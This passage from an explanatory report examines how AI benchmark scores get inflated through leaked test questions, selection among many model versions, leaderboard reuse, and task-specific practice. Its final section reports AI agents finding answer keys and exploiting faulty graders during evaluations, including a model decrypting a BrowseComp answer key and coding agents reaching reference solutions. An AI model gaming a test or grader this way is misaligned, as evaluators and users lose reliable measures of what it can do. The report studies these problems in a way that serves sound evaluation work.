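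In February 2026, OpenAI described an automated version of this approach for SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 prompted three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 had the description, the reference solution and the hidden tests. It had up to 15 turns to elicit details of the task from the other model, and could change its prompts or supply the first words of the reply. A grading model rated how much new information each response contained. OpenAI also checked the strongest cases for hints from GPT-5 that gave too much away, and people reviewed the examples it published.

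All three models reproduced solutions or task details for some tasks, but some of the published examples are stronger evidence of training on the tasks than others. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini returned details of the description and the solution, including the line numbers of the change. GPT-5.2 received part of a sentence about a missing username and described the correct repair, which also covers a missing password, but a good programmer might have guessed that. Claude quoted several lines that the reference solution deletes from Astropy, an astronomy library, together with the comment above them. Every agent receives those lines at the start of the task, so remembering them reveals little of the solution.

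The Gemini example is hard to explain without exposure to the task or its sources. It doesn't show that Google trained on the benchmark file, because the same material is in the public history of Django, the web software that the task comes from. GPT-5.2 showed a similar sign of exposure on another Django task. Its reasoning mentioned a setting that the hidden tests require but the task description omits, and correctly linked it to a later Django release. Whether a model learned a solution from the benchmark or from the project makes little difference to its score.

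A natural control would be to run the same procedure on tasks published after the models' training and count how often the grading model still reports a strong case. OpenAI doesn't report this control, but it tried the procedure on SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases and no model reproduced a complete solution. That makes it less likely that the questioning itself produced the strong cases on SWE-bench Verified.

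OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model could recite, so the probe can't show which model had seen the most. A model may also remember a solution that 15 turns of questioning don't bring out. Even a full count would not be enough to work out how many points the score gained, because a remembered solution helps only on tasks the model would otherwise fail. On SWE-bench Verified, those tasks probably include many whose hidden tests check for details missing from the description.

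## Repeated use of the same test by developers

A benchmark score can be too high even if the model's training data contained none of the test questions. Developers often test many versions of a model before release and keep the ones that score well. Some of those versions score well by luck, which inflates the published score.

### The best of 27 versions

Suppose a developer makes 27 equally good versions of a model, tests each once and publishes the highest score. Each score is the true score plus a chance error, so the version with the largest error in its favor scores highest. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the largest of the 27 is on average 2.0 standard errors above zero. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, a model with a true score of 70% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the published score would be about 74%.

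Errors are rarely independent on a fixed benchmark, because every version attempts the same questions, and luck that all the versions share doesn't affect which one wins. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two versions, then:

expected excess = m × √(1 − ρ) × standard error

Here m is the average value of the largest of k independent draws from a standard bell curve. Wang found that the standard error of a task-by-task difference is usually close to that of a single score, which implies a ρ of about 0.5. Versions of one model may have a higher ρ, which would reduce the excess further. The table applies the formula to the 500-task benchmark.

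| Versions tried | m | Excess if errors are independent (points) | Excess if ρ = 0.5 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.1 | 3.6 |

In practice, versions also differ in ability, so some of the winner's lead is real. If their true scores vary as much as their chance errors do, about half of the winner's lead over the average version is real. Testing the winner again on new tasks removes the half due to chance, because the new errors did not affect the choice.

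### When one score guides the next attempt

The calculation is harder when developers use each score to decide what to try next. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, begin with the ordinary guarantee for k systems that somebody chose without looking at the test. On n tasks, the probability that any of the k scores is wrong by more than ε is at most:

2k × exp(−2ε²n)

With 1,000 systems and 4,000 tasks, there is a 95% probability that every score is within 3.6 points of its true value. This guarantee fails if earlier scores influenced later systems, because developers can learn a little about the answers from each score.

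Blum and Hardt describe an attack that exploits repeated submissions to the same test. For example, on a test of 4,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers, the attacker submits 1,000 sheets of random answers, keeps the half that scored above 50%, and answers each question by a majority vote of those sheets. The kept sheets average only 50.6%, but the vote combines their small advantages, and the final sheet scores about 61%. It would score 50% on new questions. The false gain grows roughly with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of questions.

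Cynthia Dwork and others proposed a reusable holdout, which limits how much each query reveals about a set of held-back questions. The algorithm compares a system's score on the training data with its score on the held-back questions. If the two are close, it reports the training score, so the developer learns almost nothing new about the held-back questions. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the held-back score with random noise added. After a set number of these noisy reports, the holdout is used up.

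The Ladder is designed for leaderboards, the public rankings in a competition. Each time a participant submits a system, the organiser follows three steps:

1. Score the submission on the hidden answers.
2. If the score beats the participant's best published score by more than a fixed step η, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

A participant's score can rise by η only about 1/η times, so most submissions just bring the reply that nothing has improved. This limits the number of different sequences of feedback a participant could receive. Blum and Hardt apply the ordinary guarantee to every system that any of these sequences could lead to. After k submissions, the probability that the published score differs from the true score of the best submission by more than ε + η is at most:

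exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) × log(4k/η) + 1)

With a well-chosen η, the error shrinks in proportion to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of questions. For 4,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, the formula guarantees only that the error is below about 22 points with 95% probability, which is too loose to be much use. But the limit rises slowly with more submissions, reaching only about 25 points at 100,000.

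The Ladder did much better in experiments than the formula guarantees. Blum and Hardt adapted their attack to it, and the error in the published score was still no larger than the error expected for the luckiest of the random sheets. They also reran 1,785 submissions from a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition platform, using a version of the Ladder that sets its step size from the standard error of the difference between submissions. The rankings barely changed.

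*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that a weakness in *The Ladder* can cause severe overfitting (fitting a system to the particular questions in a test) when there are few questions. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that when participants open several accounts, the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Both algorithms also need an organiser who keeps the answers secret, whereas a developer who downloads a public benchmark can see every score in full and every task the model failed.

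### Evidence from Kaggle competitions

Kaggle competitions show how much overfitting happens in practice. Participants submit answers to the whole test set without knowing which questions count towards the public leaderboard. The other questions determine the final ranking, and participants see those scores only after the competition ends. If participants have adapted their systems to the public questions, their public scores should be higher than their final ones.

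Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found little or no sign of overfitting from repeated use of the same test in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions (*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, 2019). Even among the highest-scoring submissions, any effect was typically below 1 percentage point of accuracy. The researchers compared scores rather than ranks because chance alone can reorder competitors whose scores are close.

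Deliberate tuning to a public score can still hurt final results. In a contest on detecting the Higgs boson, the team that led the public leaderboard fell to eighth in the final ranking. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to improve its public score.

Blum and Hardt suggest one reason why overfitting is often small. If people use the test only to check whether a new system clearly beats their previous best, they are in effect following the Ladder. Roelofs and colleagues also cite work on similarities between models. When systems fail on the same questions, luck adds little to the score of the best one. Other work they cite finds that tests with more possible answers have an advantage, because a random guess is less likely to be right and developers learn less about the answer key from a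 score.

Most of the exceptions had a test set that was tiny or not split at random. One had 209 public questions and 209 private ones. Another used recordings of brain activity, and the public and private recordings came from different people, so the scores could differ even if developers had not reused the test.

Many language model benchmarks are about as small as those exceptions. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and FrontierMath Tier 4 has 41 private ones. AI developers also have more incentive to overfit than Kaggle participants, because they advertise their scores on public benchmarks, whereas Kaggle participants win on the private questions and don't benefit from overfitting to the public ones. The Kaggle result is good evidence that ordinary reuse of a large test with hidden answers does little harm, but much weaker evidence about a small test whose answers developers have.

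Kaggle's two sets of questions usually come from the same source. Comparing a system's scores on the two sets can show whether it was adapted to particular questions, but a system that is good only at that type of question will do well on both.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has no fixed answer key. It turns people's votes between pairs of anonymous models into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model i a strength π and assumes that:

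probability that model i beats model j = πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ)

On Arena's scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Arena let developers test several versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. It counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, and 10 that Google tested. Meta's tests came just before it released Llama 4, and the model it made public reached second place, according to the abstract of the version of the paper published later that year. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private versions' scores, so their data don't show how much Meta gained. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

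"The Leaderboard Illusion" describes an experiment that measured the effect of repeated tests on Chatbot Arena. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary chance error, because their confidence intervals overlapped. That is true, since each interval extended about 20 points either way. But a developer who tests several versions and publishes the best benefits from the same chance error.

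The two sides also disagreed about how large the benefit is. Singh and colleagues reported a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena, objects that the simulation's result depends on the assumed variation between versions. It also argues that Singh and colleagues mixed real differences between versions with chance error, and that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model. In Arena's own simulation, the bias was about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes.

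A rough calculation supports Arena's figure. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a rating is about 6 points, and the highest rating among 50 identical versions should be about 14 points too high. For 27 versions, the bias would be about 13 points, or 22 if each version had only 1,000 votes. Luck alone can't explain a gain of 100 points, but a gain of 13 could still move a model up a few places where ratings are close.

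Arena also said that the bias disappears as new votes come in. If it kept 3,000 old votes and added 2,000 new ones, about 60% of the bias would remain. Leaving out the votes that influenced the developer's choice of version would remove the bias immediately. Arena's policy of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several versions privately, but marks the released model's score as preliminary until it has enough new votes.

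New votes don't show what happened to the other versions. The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first response didn't address this point, since developers could still withdraw low scores without publishing them. He argues that this encourages gaming and hides useful information about how well developers are doing. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every private score.

Developers can also adapt a model to voters' tastes. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta had submitted a version of Llama 4 customised for human preference and should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the public version to the site. A customised model's rating may accurately reflect what voters like, but people who use the public version get a different model.

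### Unequal access to Arena's data

Developers whose models appear more often on Arena receive more prompts to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. On the busiest day they recorded, a single model from one of these companies took part in up to 34% of votes, compared with 3.3% for a model from the start-up Reka. Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for users.

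Arena objected to Singh and colleagues' figure of 8.8% for the share of data that went to open models, and gave 40.9% instead. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues' total is 38.6%, close to Arena's, when it also includes models whose parameters are public but whose training data or code may not be.

Old prompts are useful because people often ask the same things. In a sample from Cohere, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To measure how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. A language model judged each copy's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

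| Arena data in tuning | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena objected that a fixed set of prompts with a machine judge can't show how a model would do in live votes. This does limit the result, although the 26-point gain is large. Singh and colleagues take the flat scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, as a sign that the gain is narrow. MMLU is a poor check for this, because practice at answering chat prompts probably wouldn't teach a model much biology or law. Testing the copies on conversations from another site would show more clearly whether they had become better at answering people in general or only Arena's users.

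### Practising the kind of task

Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt call this sort of practice "training on the test task". For example, a developer might train a model on thousands of school mathematics problems in the format of GSM8K without using any of the test's own questions. The researchers consider this legitimate, but it makes comparisons between models misleading if some have had much more of this training than others.

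To correct for differences in preparation, some researchers tune every model on the same relevant examples before the test and then compare the scores. Much of the apparent advantage of newer models over older ones trained with similar amounts of computing power disappears, and some model families that seemed to differ in quality end up with similar scores. Rankings can also change. If model A goes from 62% to 66% after the tuning and model B goes from 54% to 69%, A's original lead came from its preparation. The method requires access to the models' parameters, or at least a tuning service, so outsiders can't apply it to every commercial model.

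Later work on thousands of models is partly consistent with this. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the score that only the top 2% of tuned models exceed for a given amount of computation in their original training. Before tuning, models came close to that score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but fell far below it on difficult mathematics problems. A model's score before tuning can therefore be a poor predictor of what it could do after tuning.

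The level also stayed fairly stable over time on four of the six benchmarks, including GPQA, but kept rising on mathematics. More practice on mathematics problems, better teaching methods or leaked questions could explain the rise. Scores and training budgets alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Whether practice biases a score depends on what people use the score for. Practice on school mathematics problems helps someone who needs a model to solve them, and the higher score is accurate. But anyone who treats that score as a measure of general reasoning will overestimate the model if the practice helped only with that format. Giving every model the same practice before testing also suits safety tests, because they should count abilities that outsiders could bring out with a little tuning.

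*NormGym* (2026) tests whether models can learn unfamiliar social rules by interacting with others. In that study, a 4-billion-parameter model tuned on simpler exercises about such rules did much better on new exercises of the same kind but improved only a little on the full interactive test. The exercise scores alone would have greatly overstated its progress in learning rules through interaction.

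*Skill2Env* (2026) reports that tuning a model on artificial agent tasks raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in all four scaffolds tested. The paper presents this as evidence of a general improvement. The consistent gains make it unlikely that the model had merely adapted to one scaffold, but all four scores come from the same set of command-line tasks.

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked for leaked questions by comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 tasks from the benchmarks it used, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meanings. Such a search can find copied tasks, but a training set could pass it and still consist entirely of practice for the test.

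The *Skill2Env* experiment used supervised tuning. Reinforcement learning could adapt a model more closely to a benchmark, because it rewards whatever the grader accepts. If the training tasks use the same kind of grader as the benchmark, the model may learn that grader's weaknesses along with the skill, and both would raise its score.

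## Comparing old tests with newly written questions

Researchers can check for leaked questions, or for tuning to particular questions, without access to the training data. They write new questions following the old test's method, give both sets to the same models and compare the scores. As with Kaggle's two sets of questions, this comparison doesn't detect practice on the same type of task.

### Separating leakage from difficulty

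A lower score on the new questions may only mean that they are harder. Comparing the old and new scores of a model that cannot have seen the old questions can show how much harder they are. For example, if model A finished training before the old test came out and model B finished afterwards, model A's scores can be used to estimate the difference in difficulty.

| Model | Old questions | New questions | Drop (points) |
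|---|---|---|---|
| A (cannot have seen the old test) | 70% | 64% | 6 |
| B (may have seen it) | 85% | 71% | 14 |

Model A's 6-point drop must come from difficulty or chance. If the harder questions also lowered model B's score by 6 points, the remaining 8 points of B's drop reflect an advantage that B had only on the old test. With 1,000 questions in each set, the standard error of those 8 points is at most about 2.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 200 questions in each set, the standard error could be as high as 6.2, and the same result would be inconclusive.

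Researchers rarely have a model as clean as A, so they usually test many models and look for unusually large drops in score. Faulty new questions can mislead them, because strong models lose more points than weak ones when correct answers are marked wrong.

### Rebuilding ImageNet

The best-known early comparison was in image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two tests that developers had competed on for almost ten years. For ImageNet, they collected photos uploaded to the same website at around the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to pick out those that matched their labels. The new ImageNet test had 10,000 images.

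Every model scored lower on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Chance could explain only 1 or 2 points of the drop on ImageNet. But the rankings barely changed, and the best models tended to lose the fewest points. If developers had adapted their models to the old images, the newest models would probably have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

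| Model | Old test | New test | Drop (points) | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1.6 times |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (an early model) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 1.3 times |
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 2.8 times |
| CIFAR-10, oldest method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 1.9 times |

The stable rankings are stronger evidence than the sizes of the drops. The best models lost fewer points, but their errors increased by a larger factor. Neither measure is clearly right, so the drops can't rule out a little adaptation in the newer models. The same problem affects any comparison between models with very different scores.

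Later work traced most of the ImageNet drop to how Recht and colleagues matched the new images to the old ones. They had shown each image to several workers, typically about ten, and used the share who agreed with its label to estimate how easy it was. They then chose new images with the same shares as the old ones. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) noted that the candidate photos were mostly harder than ImageNet's, which its builders had already filtered. If a candidate and an ImageNet photo were each accepted by eight of ten workers, the candidate was therefore more likely to be a harder image that had scored well by chance.

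In a simplified version of this process with invented values, matching on 10 workers' answers produces a test in which 71% of the images are as easy as intended and 29% are no easier than the unfiltered candidates. With 40 workers, the 29% falls to 9%.

Engstrom and colleagues then showed each image to 40 workers. On average, 85.2% of workers accepted the old images and 80.7% accepted the new ones, although the original measurements had made the new images look slightly easier. Correcting for this left only 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of the 11.7-point average drop unexplained. Adaptation could explain part of that remainder, but so could other differences between the two sets of photos.

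### Copying the style of GSM8K

Zhang, Da and colleagues applied the design to language models in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems in the style of the school mathematics test GSM8K. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that were meant to take the same number of steps to solve. Other people then solved every problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the answers differed. It also dropped some problems so that the remaining answers would be about as large as GSM8K's.

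The team checked the match in three ways:

- People tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of a group of five. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%.
- Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, and 4.36 from GSM1k.
- Two models trained on text older than GSM8K scored about the same on both sets.

Fourteen people are too few to detect a moderate difference in difficulty. The two old models correspond to model A in the example, but such early models probably solve too few problems for their scores to be very informative.

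The models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly all versions and sizes of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models scored lower on GSM1k, while leading models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini showed little or no drop. Some Claude models did slightly better on the new problems. A difference in difficulty between the two tests can't explain why some model families dropped and others didn't.

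To look for a link between memorisation and the drops in score on new questions, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36. (The paper's abstract gives the same figure as a squared correlation, which would mean a stronger link.) But two versions of one Mistral model had similar drops, despite assigning the highest and lowest probabilities of all the models. The Llemma models assigned the text a high probability and their scores barely dropped, although their developers had found a few GSM8K questions in the training data.

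Leakage is therefore probably only part of the explanation. Developers may also have trained on very similar problems or chosen model versions by their GSM8K scores. Even the models with large drops solved many of the new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k.

A small drop is also weak evidence that a strong model has not seen the test, because remembered answers help only on questions it would otherwise get wrong. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family with no sign of a drop. Mistral seems unlikely to have protected only that model from leaked questions, so Zhang and colleagues favour the explanation that the model could solve the problems anyway.

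*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reported that GSM8K had entered the training data of at least one recent model. The researchers gave four base models (models before tuning) a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other test questions and their answers, reproducing 80.1% of GSM8K this way. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8%.

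If every question that ERNIE reproduced counts as wrong, its GSM8K score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%. The lower score is a poor estimate of its ability, since the model might have solved some of those questions by itself. Testing it on new problems like those in GSM1k would show how many it can solve.

### Questions newer than the model

Evaluators can use questions published after a model's training data cutoff instead of writing a matching set. LiveCodeBench does this with dated problems from programming contests. If a model does much better on problems published before the cutoff than on later ones, it may have seen solutions to the earlier ones during training.

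Contests can also get harder or change their subjects. Comparing models whose training data end on different dates helps to separate these changes from leakage. If the contests became harder in June, every model's score should fall in June, whereas leakage should make each model's score fall after its own training data end. Faulty new problems would also lower every model's score from the same date.

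This design depends on accurate dates, and a developer may add newer text when tuning a model. A new contest problem can also closely resemble an old one. The questions don't stay new for long because copies spread quickly across the web, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes.

### Old questions with new details

Changing the details of old questions takes less work than writing new ones. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with replaceable names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of each. The result was 50 tests of 100 questions that require the same reasoning steps as the originals.

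Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing only the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest leakage as one explanation and argue that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

They support the second claim partly with the spread in scores across the 50 tests, which was more than 12 points for Google's Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Chance alone could produce a spread that large. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each question, its score on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart.

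The lower average scores are harder to dismiss, but the new numbers might make the arithmetic more difficult. To prevent this, the researchers used numbers similar in size to the originals and checked that models could still do the arithmetic. A template can also produce a faulty question, such as one whose answer is half a person. The researchers set rules to prevent such questions, inspected ten versions of each template, and reviewed any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

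All 21 models took the same 100 original questions, so their results aren't independent. If the original numbers happened to be easy, most models would have benefited. The differences between models are therefore more informative. Scores hardly dropped for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, but dropped more for Gemma 2 9B, the Phi-3 models and Mistral's Mathstral. Phi and Mistral models also stood out on GSM1k, so chance is a less likely explanation for their drops.

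Evaluators have tried the same approach with coding agents. MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and updates the hidden tests to match. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's tasks are original and nobody has added them to the public projects they concern, which should limit leakage. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reran the comparison with two models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

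The researchers interpret these drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points as a sign that the models had overfitted to familiar tasks. But the altered tasks could just be harder, or the rewritten tests could reject good solutions. The drops are also too similar to suggest more leakage in one model than in the other. A model from before DeepSWE's release would make a better comparison.

### Reworded questions

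Rewording a question changes its text but keeps its subject and answer. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on reworded versions of 100 questions in six subjects from the general knowledge test MMLU. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.0 points when the new versions referred to things indirectly instead of naming them. It fell by 19.8 points in both law and ethics, where a search for copies of the questions had also found high rates of leakage.

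That match supports leakage as an explanation, but indirect wording could also make questions harder, because the model has to work out what they refer to. In law, a small change of wording can also change the correct answer. If the 100 questions were divided evenly, each subject had only about 17, so a drop of 19.8 points is three or four questions per model. The researchers could separate difficulty from leakage by giving people both versions, or by rewording some questions that no model can have seen.

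The drop in scores can also be too small to reveal a leak. A model that trained on reworded copies of the old test may do well on both versions, so similar scores don't rule one out.

MMLU-CF is an alternative to MMLU that uses questions newly collected from the web. It rewords them and shuffles or replaces their answer options. A model may score lower on MMLU-CF than on MMLU because its training data included MMLU's questions, or because the new questions are harder or contain more errors.

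### Comparing two existing benchmarks

Researchers can sometimes use a related benchmark for comparison instead of writing new questions. *Prescriptive Scaling* compared scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics exam held in February 2025, with scores on MATH-500, an older set of competition problems. Models released before the exam can't have trained on its questions, while later ones might have. All the models came out after MATH-500, so any of them might have trained on that test too.

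If both scores rise with the computation used in training along similar S-shaped curves, a transformation called the logit puts them on roughly a straight line. The logit of a score p is log(p/(1 − p)). The researchers fitted:

logit(AIME score) = α + β × logit(MATH-500 score) + γ × (1 if the model came out after the exam, otherwise 0)

A positive γ means that later models do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict. For example, if γ were 0.3, a later model with a predicted AIME score of 70% would score about 76%. Across 90 models, the estimate of γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Zhang and colleagues found no clear sign of leakage, but say they can't rule out a modest effect.

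Even a significant result would have been ambiguous. New training methods might improve hard exam problems more than the easier ones in MATH-500, which would raise γ without any leak. And if later models had seen more of MATH-500, their inflated scores on it would make their AIME results look less surprising, which could hide a leak.

### Keeping questions private

Keeping test questions private prevents many of the ways they get into training data. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, publishes a leaderboard and some examples but keeps its test questions private. Outsiders can't repeat a private test or inspect its answers, so they have to trust whoever runs it to mark fairly, correct mistakes and give no developer an advantage. Errors in FrontierMath's private problems went uncorrected for a long time, even though specialists had reviewed the problems.

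New questions are also not fully private when the model runs on its developer's computers. To test commercial models on GSM1k, Zhang, Da and their team had to send the problems to the developers' servers. They believed that developers don't usually train on such requests, but held back a few problems in case the rest leaked. They also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025, which would let outsiders check the problems but end their use as a private test.

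A reserve of unseen problems helps detect leaks because a model that has seen the main set should do worse on the reserve. But a small reserve can reveal only a large leak, because the standard error is 3 points with 100 problems and a score of 90%. Testing a model on the reserve also exposes those problems to the model's developer, so evaluators can't keep reusing them to check for leaks.

### Whether private tests stay useful for longer

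A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer separate the best models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) says this has happened to GPQA. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. They found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and advise against relying on private questions alone to keep a test useful.

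Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to establish that private and public benchmarks are alike. If exactly two of the four were saturated, the Wilson interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would run from 15% to 85%.

The study also measures how close the top scores are at one moment, rather than how quickly they converged. If s₁ is the best score, s₅ the fifth best and n the number of questions, then:

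saturation = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

The last part uses √n where the ordinary standard error would use n, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results. With 1,000 questions and scores of 90% and 87%, the index is 0.87, which Akhtar and colleagues classify as high saturation. With n in place of √n, it falls to 0.01, which is low saturation. Across the 60 benchmarks, this change leaves only 18% in the same category, although their order stays similar.

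The index can't show whether questions have leaked. A leak can make a public test look less saturated. If the best model in that example gained 5 points from a leak and the fifth model gained nothing, the index would fall from 0.87 to 0.28. If all five models had seen the answers, their scores might bunch together near 100%, but the same would happen on a private test with no leak if all five had mastered the subject.

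Benchmarks with both public and private questions, such as SWE-bench Pro, would be more informative. The private tasks may be harder, so a single model's lower score on them means little. But if newer models have seen or adapted to more of the public tasks, the gap between their public and private scores should be wider.

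## Run records in which systems found answers or exploited graders

Keeping questions out of the training data doesn't help if an agent can find the answers while it takes the test. Evaluators can't detect this test-time leakage from the final score, because an agent gets the same mark whether it works out a repair, copies a published one or gets a wrong one past a faulty grader.

Evaluators need the run record to tell whether a system solved a task itself or instead found the answer or exploited the grader. The record contains the task's instructions, every command the system gave, every result it received and its final answer. It may also include the system's written reasoning, if the developer shares it.

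A model can also benefit from a faulty grader without trying to. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) found that 28.5% of 49 sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks accept an incorrect repair. Across 134 leaderboard submissions, models passed such tasks 14 percentage points more often than sounder tasks that people had rated as equally difficult. Some of that gap may come from differences in difficulty that the ratings didn't capture.

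### Small corrections on BrowseComp

BrowseComp tests agents on 1,266 questions that they answer by searching the web. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered its published scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 after improved detection software flagged runs that the first version had missed. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and obtained the answer key. The table combines the corrections from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for each model.

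| Model and set-up | Flagged runs | Treatment | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 11 | Repeated, 8 still correct | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 3 | Marked wrong | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 11 | Repeated, 5 still correct | 82.62% | 82.07% |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 9 | Marked wrong | 74.72% | 74.01% |

All four changes are smaller than the standard error, which is about 1 point on a test of this size. Sonnet's multi-agent score fell by 0.55 points, or seven questions, but only six of the repeated runs failed, and Anthropic doesn't explain the seventh lost question.

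Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and then repeated the flagged runs. The models still answered 13 of the 22 questions correctly, so finding a leaked answer doesn't mean that a model needed it. Marking all 11 flagged runs wrong for each model would have lowered both scores by 0.87 points. Anthropic did mark every flagged single-agent run wrong, so the single-agent scores may be slightly too low. Anthropic rechecked only the best single-agent set-up for each model, so scores for the other set-ups may still include leaked answers.

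### Large effects on SWE-bench Pro

Leaks had a much larger effect on SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks come from software projects that have already fixed the faults. In 2026, the score of a model that the developer Poolside was training rose by 20% (apparently percentage points) over one weekend, to about 64%. That would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much bigger models. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) say in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that staff became suspicious because the model hadn't improved similarly on other benchmarks. The staff traced the rise to reference solutions that the model could reach during the test.

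Poolside closed that leak, but its reviewers then found agents reaching solutions by other routes, and other developers' models did the same. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) gives Poolside's later scores, all from repaired versions of the tasks. A judging model and human reviewers found no significant cheating in those runs, although Poolside had designed the judge to detect only the forms of cheating the company already knew about.

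An evaluator can measure how much reachable solutions raise scores by running the same models with and without access to those solutions. Jain did this at Cursor, which makes a coding tool and the model Composer 2.5, and described it in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. The second benchmark in the table, SWE-bench Multilingual, has similar tasks in several programming languages.

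| Model | Benchmark | Usual access | Restricted access | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Opus 4.8 Max | Multilingual | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | Multilingual | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| Opus 4.6 Max | Multilingual | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

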